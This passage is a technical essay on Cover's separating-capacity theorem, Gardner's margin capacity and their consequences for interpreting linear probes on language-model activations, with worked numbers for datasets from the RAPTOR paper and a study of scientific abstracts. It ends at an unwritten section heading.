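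The probe in the 400-statement example has 4,097 weights, so its VC dimension is 4,097 and its separating capacity is 8,194. The VC dimension is the largest number of points for which the probe can fit every labeling of at least one arrangement. The separating capacity is the number of points at which it can fit half the labelings of any arrangement in general position.

When N is between d and 2d, some labelings are not linearly separable, but for large d they are a very small fraction of all labelings until N is close to 2d. With d = 4,096 and 1.5 points per dimension, fewer than one labeling in 10^150 is not separable.

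A researcher's labels aren't random, however, and the labeling she cares about could be one of the few that aren't linearly separable. *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* studied labels that depend on where the points are. A perceptron is a linear threshold unit, and "storing" a pattern means giving it the right label. The capacity can drop below two patterns per weight if similar patterns have to get different labels. It can't drop below one if the patterns are in general position, because every labeling is then separable up to one pattern per weight.

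### Two misreadings

With 2,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, a hyperplane through the origin fails to separate exactly half of all labelings. With 1,900 points, it still fails on about 1%. People sometimes take the theorem to mean that a hyperplane can always separate up to 2d points. For example, Levin (2026), in *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space*, writes that a hyperplane in n dimensions can divide "almost any configuration of up to 2n points into any desired binary partition". He gives 2,000 points in 1,000 dimensions as an example, and the hyperplane in his formula passes through the origin.

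The claim that "any desired" partition is separable holds only up to d points. Levin's statement that the separable fraction approaches 1 as the dimension grows is true at any fixed load (samples per dimension) below 2. At a load of exactly 2, the fraction is one half in every dimension.

P(N,d) concerns only the training points, so the threshold doesn't measure accuracy on new data. With random labels, a probe can fit its training set perfectly below a load of 1 and almost certainly can't well above 2, but its expected held-out accuracy is 50% at every load because the training data contain no information about the new labels. With real labels, a probe trained at a load of 5 might misclassify some of its training examples and still do well on new ones.

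Cover treated new points as a separate problem, calling a new point ambiguous if two hyperplanes that fit the training labels put it in different classes. By the lemma used to prove the theorem, this happens for C(N,d−1) of the C(N,d) separable dichotomies. For large d, the ratio is close to 1 up to a load of 2, then falls slowly, reaching about one half at a load of 3. Random labels almost never fit at that load, but when they do, about half of all new points are still ambiguous. Cover pointed out that this calculation assumes random labels and ignores the tendency of real patterns to cluster by category.

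### What if the hyperplane must leave a margin?

Cover's count treats a hyperplane that barely misses a point the same as one that stays far from all of them. In 1988, the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated how many points a hyperplane can separate with a given margin. She was studying networks that store memories, where a margin lets the network recall a pattern even when a few entries are wrong.

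To give the margin units, she assumed that each input coordinate is random, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the labels are random too. A probe separates the points with margin κ if

$$\frac{y_i\,(w \cdot x_i)}{\lVert w \rVert} \ge \kappa \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The left side is the distance from the point to the hyperplane, negative if the point is on the wrong side. So κ is a distance measured in standard deviations of a single coordinate. Each input vector has length about √d, which is 64 for d = 4,096, so a margin of κ = 1 is about 1/64 of the length of a typical input.

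The largest load at which a hyperplane can still achieve margin κ is

$$\alpha(\kappa) = \left[\int_{-\kappa}^{\infty} (t+\kappa)^2 \varphi(t)\,dt\right]^{-1} = \frac{1}{(1+\kappa^2)\,\Phi(\kappa) + \kappa\,\varphi(\kappa)},$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The second form comes from expanding the square and integrating term by term. At κ = 0, the denominator is Φ(0) = 1/2 and the capacity is 2, as in Cover's theorem. At κ = 1 the denominator is 2 × 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.925, which gives a capacity of 0.52.

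| Margin κ | Capacity α(κ) | Dimensions per example, 1/α(κ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 4.99 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 10.0 |

The last column extends the idea that each example uses up half a dimension. *Another look at the Gardner problem* (Stojnic, 2013) proves the formula in a way that shows directly how much each example uses up. The proof uses inequalities that compare random processes to reduce the problem to comparing the lengths of two random vectors. One has d standard normal coordinates, so its squared length is about d. The other has one coordinate per example, equal to t + κ if that is positive and zero otherwise, where t is standard normal. Its squared length is about N times the integral in the formula. The probe can achieve the margin if the second vector is shorter than the first. With κ = 0, half of the examples contribute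 nothing and the other half contribute 1 on average, which gives half a dimension per example.

Solving the formula for κ gives the largest margin possible at a given load, which is about 3.0 for 400 examples and 4,097 weights. If the activation vectors were like Gardner's random inputs, a probe could fit 400 meaningless labels and keep every training point at least about three standard deviations from the hyperplane. Real activation vectors have correlated coordinates with very different variances, so the 3.0 doesn't apply to them. Even so, a positive margin at such a low load isn't evidence that the labels are meaningful.

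### How Gardner's method differs from Cover's

Cover fixed the points and counted the labelings that some weight vector can produce. Gardner also fixed one random labeling and measured the fraction V of weight vectors of a given length that produce it with margin κ. When κ = 0, V is the fraction of all directions in weight space that lie in that labeling's cone.

As the load rises, V shrinks. *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) describes this using the overlap q, the cosine of the angle between two typical solutions. With few examples, the solutions fill a large region and q is near 0. Each new example cuts away part of the region, so the remaining solutions are more alike. Capacity is the load at which q reaches 1 and only one direction is left.

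Gardner needed the typical value of log V over random examples, and this is hard to average directly. She used a technique from the physics of disordered magnets called the replica trick, which rests on the identity

$$\langle \log V \rangle = \lim_{n \to 0} \frac{\langle V^n \rangle - 1}{n}.$$

For a whole number n, V^n is the fraction of sets of n weight vectors in which every vector fits the same examples, and this fraction can be averaged. One then treats the average as a formula in n and lets n go to zero. *A theory of learning with constrained weight-distribution* (2022) gives the full calculation, assuming replica symmetry, which means that every pair of the n weight vectors has the same overlap.

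Neither step is rigorous, and *On the capacity of neural networks* warns that replica symmetry can fail in some problems. The result is correct here, though, and Stojnic notes that other mathematicians had proved the formula before he found his simpler argument. *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989) calls this problem a rather simple case, because the set of solutions is convex and good algorithms can reach the limit.

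Cover's result is exact for every N and d and assumes only that the points are in general position. Gardner's holds in the limit where N and d grow in a fixed ratio, and it depends on the distribution of the inputs. But it also covers margins and can be used to calculate things that Cover's count can't, such as how many weight vectors make a given number of errors.

It can also handle restrictions on the weights. The constrained-weights paper considers weights that must follow a given distribution, as connection strengths in a brain might. Requiring a normal distribution with a mean equal to its standard deviation halves the capacity to one pattern per weight. Requiring a lognormal distribution, which allows only positive weights, limits the capacity to at most about 0.74 patterns per weight. So the rule of two patterns per weight applies only to weights that are free to take any value.

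### A few positives among many negatives

Most of the 2^N dichotomies are nearly balanced, so P(N,d) mainly describes balanced labelings. Many properties a researcher might want to detect are rare, so a training set could have one positive example for every hundred negatives. Cover's theorem doesn't separately count the separable labelings with that ratio, because their number depends on where the points are, as it did for the two-against-two splits of four points in the plane.

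Whether label imbalance matters depends on the probe's bias term. Without one, the hyperplane must pass through the origin, and the probe needs y_i (w · x_i) > 0 for every example. If the inputs are also as likely to fall at x as at −x, the vectors y_i x_i have the same distribution whatever the labels are. A labeling with one positive, or none, is then exactly as likely to be separable as a balanced one.

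With a bias, the all-negative labeling becomes trivial, because the probe can push the hyperplane out past every point. With a few positives, it can move the hyperplane part of the way. Let the hyperplane lie at distance θ from the origin, on the side where the probe puts the positives. Each positive example then has to be at least θ beyond the origin, which is like demanding a margin of θ. Each negative can be up to θ on the wrong side of the origin, which is like demanding a margin of −θ. If p is the share of positives, the average cost per example in dimensions is

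$$\frac{p}{\alpha(\theta)} + \frac{1-p}{\alpha(-\theta)},$$

and the capacity is one over the smallest value that this can take as θ varies.

With 10% positives, the best θ is 0.86. Each positive then uses 1.64 dimensions and each negative 0.10, so the average is 0.26 dimensions per example and the capacity is 3.9 examples per weight. The table gives the capacity for other shares of positives.

| Share of positives | Capacity (examples per weight) | Examples for d = 4,097 |
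|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 8,200 |
| 25% | 2.4 | 9,900 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 16,000 |
| 1% | 19 | 79,000 |
| 0.1% | about 120 | 490,000 |

This is Gardner's formula for biased labels, written in simpler notation. Gardner (1987) studied patterns whose entries are more often +1 than −1 and found that the capacity increases as the patterns become more correlated. Her network had no explicit bias, but inputs with a nonzero mean can replace one, because a small shift in all the weights adds nearly the same constant to every output. Consistent with this, Berg and Engel (1997) found in *The cell spectrum of perceptrons with biased patterns* that the size of the input bias doesn't matter as long as it isn't zero.

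The evidence for these figures is a little weaker than for the balanced case. Stojnic proved that the capacity can't exceed Gardner's value. His proof that a probe can reach it requires a margin above a certain size, so it doesn't cover unbalanced labels with κ = 0.

The limit is far higher still when there is only one positive. In *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, Gorban and Tyukin (2017) asked when a hyperplane can separate one input from all the others, because they wanted to correct individual mistakes of an AI system without retraining it. They proved that this is possible even when the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension. For example, if 2.7 million points are drawn uniformly at random from a 100-dimensional ball, the probability is more than 99% that every one of them can be separated from all the rest.

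The hyperplane that separates a point x from the others is at right angles to the line from the ball's centre to x, at a distance from the centre of 1/√2 of the radius. Almost all the volume of a ball in 100 dimensions is near its surface, so x almost certainly lies beyond the hyperplane. Any other given point has a probability of at most 2^−51 of lying beyond it, so even one failure is unlikely among the trillions of pairs formed by 2.7 million points. The argument needs a probe with a bias, because the hyperplane does not pass through the centre, and it needs points that are independent and well spread out. Gorban and Tyukin proved versions for points distributed uniformly in a ball and for points in a cube with independent coordinates.

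This example is consistent with Cover's theorem, even though its load is about 27,000. Gorban and Tyukin call a set of points linearly separable if a hyperplane can separate each point from all the others, whereas Cover's theorem counts all the dichotomies. The 2.7 million points have about 10^812,781 dichotomies, and hyperplanes can produce only about 10^485 of them, including the 2.7 million that put a single point in class +.

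## What does a perfect training fit show when a probe has a few hundred examples?

If the 400 activation vectors are linearly independent, a probe with 4,097 weights would reach 100% training accuracy even if the researcher chose each label by coin toss. She can therefore predict the perfect fit before looking at the model.

A likelihood ratio measures how much an observation should change her mind. It is the probability of the observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true:

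$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{\Pr(\text{perfect fit} \mid \text{the layer encodes truth linearly})}{\Pr(\text{perfect fit} \mid \text{the labels are random})}$$

She should update her odds on the hypothesis by multiplying them by this ratio. With N = 400 and d = 4,097, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1. If she thought there was a 30% chance that the layer encodes truth, she should still think so after seeing the perfect fit.

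Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on every layer of nine language models in *Exploring Concept Depth*. One of their datasets, about the size of this example, has 500 questions about whether a coin is still heads up after several people have flipped it or left it alone. They held out at least a fifth of the questions, so each probe had at most 400 training examples. One of the models, LLaMA-2 7B, has width 4,096. At any layer where the activation vectors were linearly independent, a probe could fit the training questions perfectly, so training accuracy can't distinguish between such layers. But held-out accuracy was 54.5% at the first layer, 61.5% a quarter of the way through the network and 91.5% halfway through.

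### Giving the probe fewer weights

A perfect fit becomes informative if the probe has fewer weights or more examples. Researchers often reduce the number of weights with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the activation vectors vary most. If they keep the first 255 directions and describe each statement by its coordinates along them, d is 256, including the bias. Principal component analysis doesn't use the labels, so P(N,d) still gives the probability that a random labeling is separable.

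The top of the likelihood ratio can't be more than 1, so the ratio can't be more than 1/P(N,d).

| Coordinates kept | Free weights d | Load | P(400,d) | Largest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4,097 | 0.098 | 1 | 1 |
| 255 | 256 | 1.56 | 1 − 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.000000008 |
| 199 | 200 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 127 | 128 | 3.1 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 6 × 10¹² |

With 256 weights, the probe fails on only about one random labeling in 120 million, so a perfect fit is still worthless as evidence. With 200 weights, N is exactly 2d and a perfect fit at most doubles the odds. With 128 weights, a perfect fit all but rules out random labels. (The normal approximation gives 3 × 10⁻¹³ for the last row, about twice the exact value, because it is less accurate so far from the mean.)

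The last row holds only if she chose the 127 coordinates without looking at the labels. Suppose she instead searches the 4,096 original coordinates for the 127 that best predict truth. There are about 10^244 sets of 127 coordinates, and on average more than 10^230 of them would separate a random labeling of the 400 statements, so a perfect fit after such a search is not surprising.

Even without a search, the ratio of 6 × 10¹² compares linear encoding only with random labels. If her true statements tend to name better-known cities than her false ones, a layer that encodes fame but not truth could also give a perfect fit.

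### What does logistic regression do when a perfect fit exists?

When a hyperplane splits the training statements perfectly, multiplying w and b by a larger and larger constant c brings the logistic loss as near to zero as one likes. If y_i (w · x_i + b) was at least 1 for every statement, the loss after the multiplication is at most

$$400 \log(1 + e^{-c}),$$

which is 125 for c = 1, 0.018 for c = 10 and 8 × 10⁻⁷ for c = 20. The loss never reaches zero, so it has no finite minimum. Meanwhile the probability that the probe assigns to the right answer, for a statement where y_i (w · x_i + b) was exactly 1, rises from 73% to 99.995% as c goes from 1 to 10. High confidence on the training examples is therefore no better as evidence than high accuracy.

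Gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, never reaches a minimum on such data. The weights keep growing, ever more slowly, while the hyperplane turns towards the one with the largest margin. The software stops when the improvements fall below some tolerance or when it reaches a maximum number of steps, and the resulting hyperplane depends on which happens first.

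The training data don't determine the probe's weights. The equations w · x_i + b = y_i are 400 conditions on 4,097 weights (counting b), so their solutions form a space of 3,697 dimensions. Any vector perpendicular to all 400 enlarged activation vectors can be added to the weights without changing the training outputs. Gradient descent from zero never adds such a vector, because each step is a weighted sum of the training vectors. From a random starting point, it keeps whatever perpendicular part it started with.

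Most researchers add a penalty on large weights, (λ/2)‖w‖², to the average loss. The total then has a single finite minimum, whose position depends on λ. As λ approaches zero, the direction of w approaches the one that a support vector machine would find. When λ is very large, the weights stay near zero, where the logistic loss is almost a straight line, and w is nearly proportional to the sum of the y_i x_i. With equal numbers of true and false statements, this is the direction of a mass-mean probe. Intermediate values of λ give probes somewhere between these two standard methods.

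### When does the logistic estimate exist?

Statisticians call the weights that minimise the loss without a penalty the maximum likelihood estimate. Apart from borderline cases, this estimate exists exactly when no hyperplane separates the training examples. Emmanuel Candès and Pragya Sur calculated the load above which it exists, for normally distributed inputs and in the limit where N and d grow in a fixed ratio. The threshold is N = 2d if the labels are independent of the inputs, as in Cover's theorem. It is higher if the labels depend on the inputs, because a hyperplane can then separate the examples up to a larger load.

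In their model, each input has a coordinate u along the direction that matters, with mean 0 and variance 1, and its label is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−γu)). The constant γ is the strength of the signal. The number of dimensions that each example uses up is

$$h(\gamma) = \min_{t}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\, Z - tV)^2\right],$$

where V = yu and Z is an independent standard normal variable. The threshold load is 1/h(γ). Without a signal, the best t is 0 and h is the average of max(0, Z)², which is 1/2, the same half dimension per example as before. With a signal, V is usually positive, so a positive t makes more of the terms zero and each example uses up less.

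The table gives approximate thresholds for three signal strengths. The second column is the accuracy of someone who knew the right direction exactly.

| Signal γ | Best possible accuracy | Threshold load | Threshold N for d = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 256 |
| 2 | 78% | 2.9 | 370 |
| 4 | 87% | 4.5 | 580 |

With 400 statements and 128 weights, the load is 3.1 statements per weight. Labels with a signal of 4 would almost certainly be separable, but labels with a signal of 2 probably wouldn't be, even though the concept is encoded. A probe's failure to fit perfectly at this load therefore doesn't show that the encoding is absent.

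### Separability tests on six datasets

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, designed a probe around this problem. RAPTOR is logistic regression with a penalty whose strength, λ, they tune separately for each layer. They put all coordinates on the same scale using the training set, fit the probe at 100 values of λ and keep the value with the highest validation accuracy. Then they refit on the training and validation examples together, convert the weights back to the original coordinates and scale them to length 1. They call the result a concept vector. Steering means adding a multiple of this vector to a model's activations while the model runs, which can push its output towards the concept or away from it.

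They justified the penalty by arguing that labeled activation vectors are often nearly separable, and they checked this on their training sets. For each of six datasets and each of a model's 28 layers, they trained three linear support vector machines, each with a different, very large penalty on errors. They counted the layer as separable for that dataset if any of the three made no training errors. By this test, 152 of the 168 combinations of dataset and layer (90.5%) were separable.

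We can use Cover's probability to interpret this number, but we need N and d, which Gao and colleagues don't report for this test. We can reconstruct most of them. Two of their models have 28 layers, Gemma-7B (width 3,072) and Qwen2.5-7B (width 3,584). Jin and colleagues use five of the six datasets and list their sample sizes, which are consistent with the accuracies that Gao and colleagues report. For example, RAPTOR's average accuracies over five random splits of CounterFact are all multiples of 0.025 percentage points, up to rounding, as they would be if each test set had 800 examples.

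The loads in the table are calculated for Gemma-7B (d = 3,073), assuming that 60% of each dataset was used for training. They would be about 14% lower for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column is RAPTOR's held-out accuracy on Gemma-7B, at the layer that did best on the validation set.

| Dataset | What the labels mark | Training examples | Load | Separable layers (of 28) | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
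| Cities | true or false claims about where cities are | 898 | 0.29 | 26 | 98.8% |
| CounterFact | true or false factual claims | 2,400 | 0.78 | 22 | 80.7% |
| CommonClaim | true or false common knowledge | 3,600 | 1.17 | 24 | 72.6% |
| Sarcasm | sarcastic or sincere headlines | 3,600 | 1.17 | 28 | 89.6% |
| STSA | positive or negative film reviews | 4,152 | 1.35 | 26 | 93.2% |
| HateXplain | hate speech in online posts | unknown | unknown | 26 | 75.4% |

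All five known loads are below 2, and they would be even if every example outside the test set had gone into training. At the largest load, 1.35, fewer than one random labeling in 10^100 is not separable. Random labels should therefore have given 28 separable layers for each of these datasets, and the real labels gave slightly fewer. So for these five, the result gives no evidence about whether the models encode the concepts. HateXplain could be an exception, because the full collection has about 20,000 posts. If Gao and colleagues used all of them, the load would be near 4 and chance could not explain 26 separable layers.

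The 16 failures are harder to explain than the 152 successes. Cities and CounterFact have fewer training examples than the probe has weights, so every labeling is separable if the activation vectors are linearly independent, but the probe still failed at eight layers across the two datasets. Load doesn't explain the pattern either, since the probe failed at six layers on CounterFact and at none on Sarcasm, which has more examples.

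One possible cause is that some layers break general position. If every statement ends with the same full stop, the vectors at the final token start out identical and diverge only as information arrives from earlier tokens. Jin and colleagues found first-layer accuracies close to 50% on CounterFact and Cities for most models, but around 70% on STSA and Sarcasm, which fits this explanation. The other possible cause is that the support vector machine stopped too early. Gao and colleagues report convergence warnings in a fair number of runs and treat the test as a diagnostic, not a proof. They also tried the perceptron rule, which corrects the weights after each mistake, and it found only 144 separable combinations in 2,000 passes through the data. Computing the rank of each activation matrix would show which cause was at work.

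### How much does the penalty matter?

The choice among perfect or near-perfect fits can affect held-out accuracy. Gao and colleagues compared RAPTOR with four other methods on six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Averaged over all models and datasets, held-out accuracy was 86.6% for RAPTOR, 86.4% for xRFM, a more elaborate nonlinear method, and 84.9% for GCS, which samples directions from a distribution fitted to many probes. It was 83.6% for the same logistic regression with a preset penalty and 82.7% for the difference between class averages.

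RAPTOR and the version with the preset penalty minimise the same loss on the same examples and differ only in the penalty strength λ. On Cities, with Gemma-7B, both reach 98.8%. On CommonClaim, RAPTOR reaches 72.6% and the preset version 65.9%. At these loads the probe has enough weights to fit every training example, and when the labels are hard to predict, a weak penalty lets it do so.

RAPTOR's small lead over xRFM is less secure. It is largest on CounterFact, at 1.9 percentage points, but it fell to 0.01 points when Gao and colleagues split the data so that no subject appeared in both training and testing.

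They also measured how much the probe's direction depends on the particular training examples. They refitted the probe 20 times, each time dropping 20% of the training data, and averaged the absolute cosine similarity between pairs of the resulting directions. A value of 1 means that the directions were all the same. They did this at every layer for six datasets and three models, then averaged over layers. The median over the 18 combinations of dataset and model was 0.99 for the difference between class averages, which was also the least accurate method, 0.95 for GCS, 0.90 for RAPTOR, 0.81 for the preset penalty and 0.70 for xRFM.

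Their theoretical model explains why λ affects stability. It splits the weight vector into a part of length α along the true direction and a part of length σ at right angles to it, which is noise. For two probes trained on independent samples, the cosine is about

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2 + \sigma^2},$$

and λ changes the balance between α and σ.

But the samples in the experiment weren't independent. Two samples that each contain 80% of the data share at least three quarters of their examples, and four fifths on average. If the load is low and the activation vectors are nearly perpendicular, a probe's direction is close to the sum of the y_i x_i, so probes trained on the two samples would have a cosine of about 0.8 even if the labels were random. Real activation vectors are far from perpendicular, so 0.8 is only a rough benchmark, but it makes 0.90 weaker evidence of stability than it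 seems. On Gemma-7B, RAPTOR's averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.88. Repeating the test with shuffled labels would show how much of this stability comes from the shared examples.

The steering results include another perfect score that was guaranteed. Gao and colleagues added the concept vector to a layer's activations until the probe gave the concept a probability of at least 0.9999, or at most 0.0001 when steering away from it, and this succeeded every time. The probe's logit is linear in the activations, so a formula gives the exact amount to add. In a better test, a language model rated the sentiment of each text from 1 to 10 without being told which method had produced it. RAPTOR's texts averaged 2.88, GCS's 2.14 and unsteered text 1.74. This suggests that the direction has a modest effect on what the model writes.

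### Scientific abstracts, with more examples than weights

To test whether pairs of scientific fields are separable, Saglam and colleagues also counted errors on the training data, and they describe no held-out set for this test. They set the support vector machine's error penalty to 10^10 and allowed up to a billion steps.

The datasets of abstracts are large enough for a perfect fit to be informative, unlike the RAPTOR datasets. Computer science, mathematics, physics and statistics have 20,000 abstracts each, biology has 16,764, and electrical engineering has 14,560. Each pair of fields therefore has between 31,324 and 40,000 points. The table gives the loads and the number of separable pairs at each model's best layer.

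| Model | Free weights d | Load, smallest to largest pair | Separable pairs (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 | 5,121 | 6.1–7.8 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,097 | 7.6–9.8 | 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,097 | 7.6–9.8 | 14 |
| GPT-J | 4,097 | 7.6–9.8 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,585 | 8.7–11.2 | 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,073 | 10.2–13.0 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,305 | 13.6–17.4 | 13 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,601 | 19.6–25.0 | 8 |
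| GPT-2 Large | 1,281 | 24.5–31.2 | 5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,025 | 30.6–39.0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 | 769 | 40.7–52.0 | 0 |

Even at the lowest load, 6.1, a random labeling is separable with probability below 10^−3,000, so chance cannot plausibly explain any of the separable pairs.

A model that fails the test may still tell the fields apart well. GPT-2 separates no pair perfectly, but its accuracy at its best layer averages 96.7%. With random labels at that load, a counting argument based on Cover's theorem shows that even the best hyperplane would almost certainly classify less than 75% of the points correctly.

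Saglam and colleagues found that larger models in the same family separate more pairs and attributed this to their wider activation vectors, which they think can capture more complex meaning. A wider model also gives the hyperplane more weights, which makes it easier to fit the last few difficult abstracts. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-J all have width 4,096, so N and d are the same for all three, but only Llama separates computer science from electrical engineering. That difference must come from the activation vectors themselves. The separation may depend on a few technical terms, because when Saglam and colleagues masked rare words in the abstracts, this pair stopped being separable at a masking threshold of only 10%, while the other pairs remained highly separable up to 50 or 60%.

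They ran a similar test on instructions, giving models the same questions with and without a sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning. A hyperplane could separate the two versions. Their smallest question set has 8,792 school mathematics problems, which give 17,584 points and a load of at least 3.4 even for the widest model, so chance doesn't explain this result either. They did use a held-out test set for a detector of harmful prompts, which sorted prompts into four types with 94% accuracy, but the detector was a six-layer neural network, not a linear probe.

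The rule of excluding fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts compares the size of one field with the model's width, but separability depends on the total number of points being compared. Two fields with 4,000 abstracts each would pass the rule and give 8,000 points. For a model of width 4,096, 2d is 8,194 (counting the bias term in d), so a random labeling of them would be separable with probability 98.5%. For Mistral Small 3, it would be practically certain.

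The rule can also exclude too much. Comparing a field's 3,900 abstracts with the 20,000 from computer science would give a load of 5.8 examples per weight at width 4,096. The capacity for labels that unbalanced is only about 3, so a perfect fit would have been real evidence.

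## When can a probe with more dimensions than examples still be right about new ones?

The researcher with 500 statements set 100 of them aside. If all 500 enlarged activation vectors are linearly independent, a probe with 4,097 weights can fit the 400 training statements perfectly and give the other 100 any labels. So one probe with 100% training accuracy can get all 100 held-out statements right, while another gets all of them wrong. Her held-out accuracy depends on whether truth has some regular relation to the activations, and on which separating hyperplane her training method picks.

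### Cover's ambiguous points

Cover wanted to correct the belief that a "large number" of training patterns is enough to determine how a threshold unit will respond to a new one. A random separable labeling of N points leaves a new point ambiguous with probability C(N,d−1)/C(N,d). Suppose the training points are three corners of a square and the new point is the fourth. With a bias, d = 3 and the probability is C(3,2)/C(3,3) = 6/8. When N is less than d, the numerator and denominator both equal 2^N, so every new point in general position is ambiguous.

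The limit for large d comes from comparing the two sums. The denominator has one term more than the numerator, the one with k = d − 1. Moving down from any term to the one before it multiplies it by

$$\binom{N-1}{k-1} \Big/ \binom{N-1}{k} = \frac{k}{N-k}.$$

Near the top of the sum, k is close to d. If the load is β, so that N = βd, this factor is close to r = 1/(β − 1). At loads above 2, r is less than 1 and the terms shrink geometrically. If the top term is T, the denominator is proportional to T(1 + r + r² + …) and the numerator to T(r + r² + …), so their ratio is r. At loads of 2 or less the terms don't shrink as we move down, the top term is a negligible part of the total, and the ratio tends to 1:

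$$\Pr(\text{ambiguous}) \to \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \beta \le 2,\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{\beta-1} & \text{if } \beta > 2.\end{cases}$$

At a load of 4, one new point in three is ambiguous. A probe with 4,097 weights reaches that load at about 16,400 statements. Reducing the ambiguous share to one in ten takes a load of 11, or about 45,000 statements, and reducing it to one in a hundred takes more than 400,000. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* points out that the separating capacity is therefore also the load beyond which unambiguous answers become probable.

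These figures apply only to random labels, so they don't rule out an accurate probe trained on 400 examples. Cover noted that his calculation also ignores the tendency of training algorithms to put the hyperplane in the middle of the gap between the classes. And it counts a point as ambiguous even if nearly all the separating hyperplanes classify it the same way. It therefore measures how often the training labels determine a new point's label, and a probe can still be right about most of the ambiguous points.

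### Duin's objection

Robert Duin, a pattern-recognition researcher, taught Cover's curves to students for 25 years as a reason to avoid feature spaces with more dimensions than examples. The field had a similar rule of thumb, to use at most half as many features as examples. Duin explains on his blog, 37steps, that he stopped because neural networks and support vector machines kept giving good results on problems that broke the rule. He still thinks the mathematics is right, but he now thinks it is irrelevant to almost any real application, because real labels aren't random. People choose a problem and its measurements using what they already know, which rules out nearly all the bad labelings. Similar objects also tend to belong to the same class and to lie near one another, a property he calls compactness.

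The objection shows that a classifier that could have fitted any training labels may still predict the labels of new examples. A perfect training fit is still uninformative, since it would have happened with or without compactness.

Assuming compactness also helps a probing researcher less than it helps an engineer. An engineer building a classifier for handwritten digits picks measurements that ought to bring similar digits together. Nobody picked a language model's activations to bring true statements together, and the researcher is trying to find out whether they do. She can't assume compactness, so she has to look for its consequences on new examples.

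(Duin makes the same complaint about the error bounds based on VC dimension, which he says assume that all labelings are equally probable. They don't. They hold for any relation between points and labels, including the worst one, and this is why they are so pessimistic about the others.)

### Two Gaussian classes

A simple model shows how much compactness a probe needs. Suppose that the activation vector of a statement is

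$$x = y\mu + z,$$

where y is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, μ is a fixed vector, and z is independent normal noise with variance 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates. True statements then scatter around μ and false ones around −μ. The classes are symmetric about the origin, so the probe needs no bias and d = 4,096. If the length |μ| is 0, the labels are random.

With |μ| = 2, someone who knew μ exactly could classify new statements with accuracy Φ(2), or 98%. But comparing statements in pairs would hardly separate the two classes, because two true statements are typically 90.5 apart, and a true one and a false one are 90.6 apart.

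The difference between class averages finds the pattern by pooling all the examples. With equal numbers of true and false statements, half of this difference is

$$w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i = \mu + \varepsilon,$$

where ε is noise with variance 1/N in each coordinate. Each coordinate of ε is tiny, but there are d of them, so |ε|² is about d/N. For N = 400 this is 10.24, which makes the noise in w longer (3.2) than the signal (2).

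For a new statement,

$$y(w \cdot x) = w \cdot \mu + y(w \cdot z),$$

and the probe is right if this is positive. The last term is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation |w|, so the accuracy is Φ(w · μ/|w|). In high dimensions ε is nearly perpendicular to μ, so w · μ is close to |μ|² and |w|² is close to |μ|² + d/N. This gives

$$\text{held-out accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{|\mu|^2}{\sqrt{|\mu|^2 + d/N}}\right).$$

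With |μ| = 2 and N = 400, the fraction is 4/√14.24 = 1.06, and the accuracy is 86%.

Training accuracy differs because each training example is itself part of w. Example i contributes x_i/N (with its sign) to the sum, and this adds |x_i|²/N, or about d/N, to its own score. The average score is then |μ|² + d/N instead of |μ|², with the same spread as before, so

$$\text{training accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{|\mu|^2 + d/N}\right).$$

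| Examples N | Length of μ | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 400 | 2 | 99.99% | 86% |
| 4,000 | 0 | 84% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 2 | 99% | 96% |

With 400 examples, random labels and real ones give almost the same training accuracy, and the difference shows only on new statements. (The first row is just short of 100% because a class-mean probe doesn't try to separate the training points. On average it gets about 0.3 of the 400 wrong.)

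The load in the second row is about 0.1, so every new statement is ambiguous in Cover's sense, yet the probe still classifies about 86% of them correctly. Solving the formula for N gives about 710 statements for 90% accuracy and, for 95%, about 2,100, or roughly half the number of weights. |μ|² must be at least comparable to √(d/N), so when the signal is weak, doubling the distance between the classes cuts the number of examples needed to about a sixteenth.

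### Accuracy improves before the direction does

The cosine of the angle between w and μ is

$$\cos(w,\mu) \approx \frac{|\mu|}{\sqrt{|\mu|^2 + d/N}},$$

and held-out accuracy is Φ(|μ| cos(w, μ)). For |μ| = 2 and N = 400 the cosine is 0.53, so the learned direction is 58 degrees away from the true one, and 72% of its squared length is noise. This noise does little harm to classification because new statements have only a modest amount of variance along any one direction, including this one.

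It does more harm if the researcher wants the direction itself. Suppose that a colleague trains another probe on 400 different statements. Both probes are 86% accurate, but the expected cosine between them is only

$$\frac{|\mu|^2}{|\mu|^2 + d/N} = 0.28.$$

This is the same expression as in Gao and colleagues' theory of direction stability, with the noise length written in terms of d and N. If the two of them compared their vectors, they might think they had found different concepts.

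With 4,000 statements, the cosine with μ rises to 0.89 and the cosine between two such probes to 0.80. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 with μ takes about 9,500 statements, while 2,100 are enough for 95% accuracy.

### Most separating hyperplanes are poor

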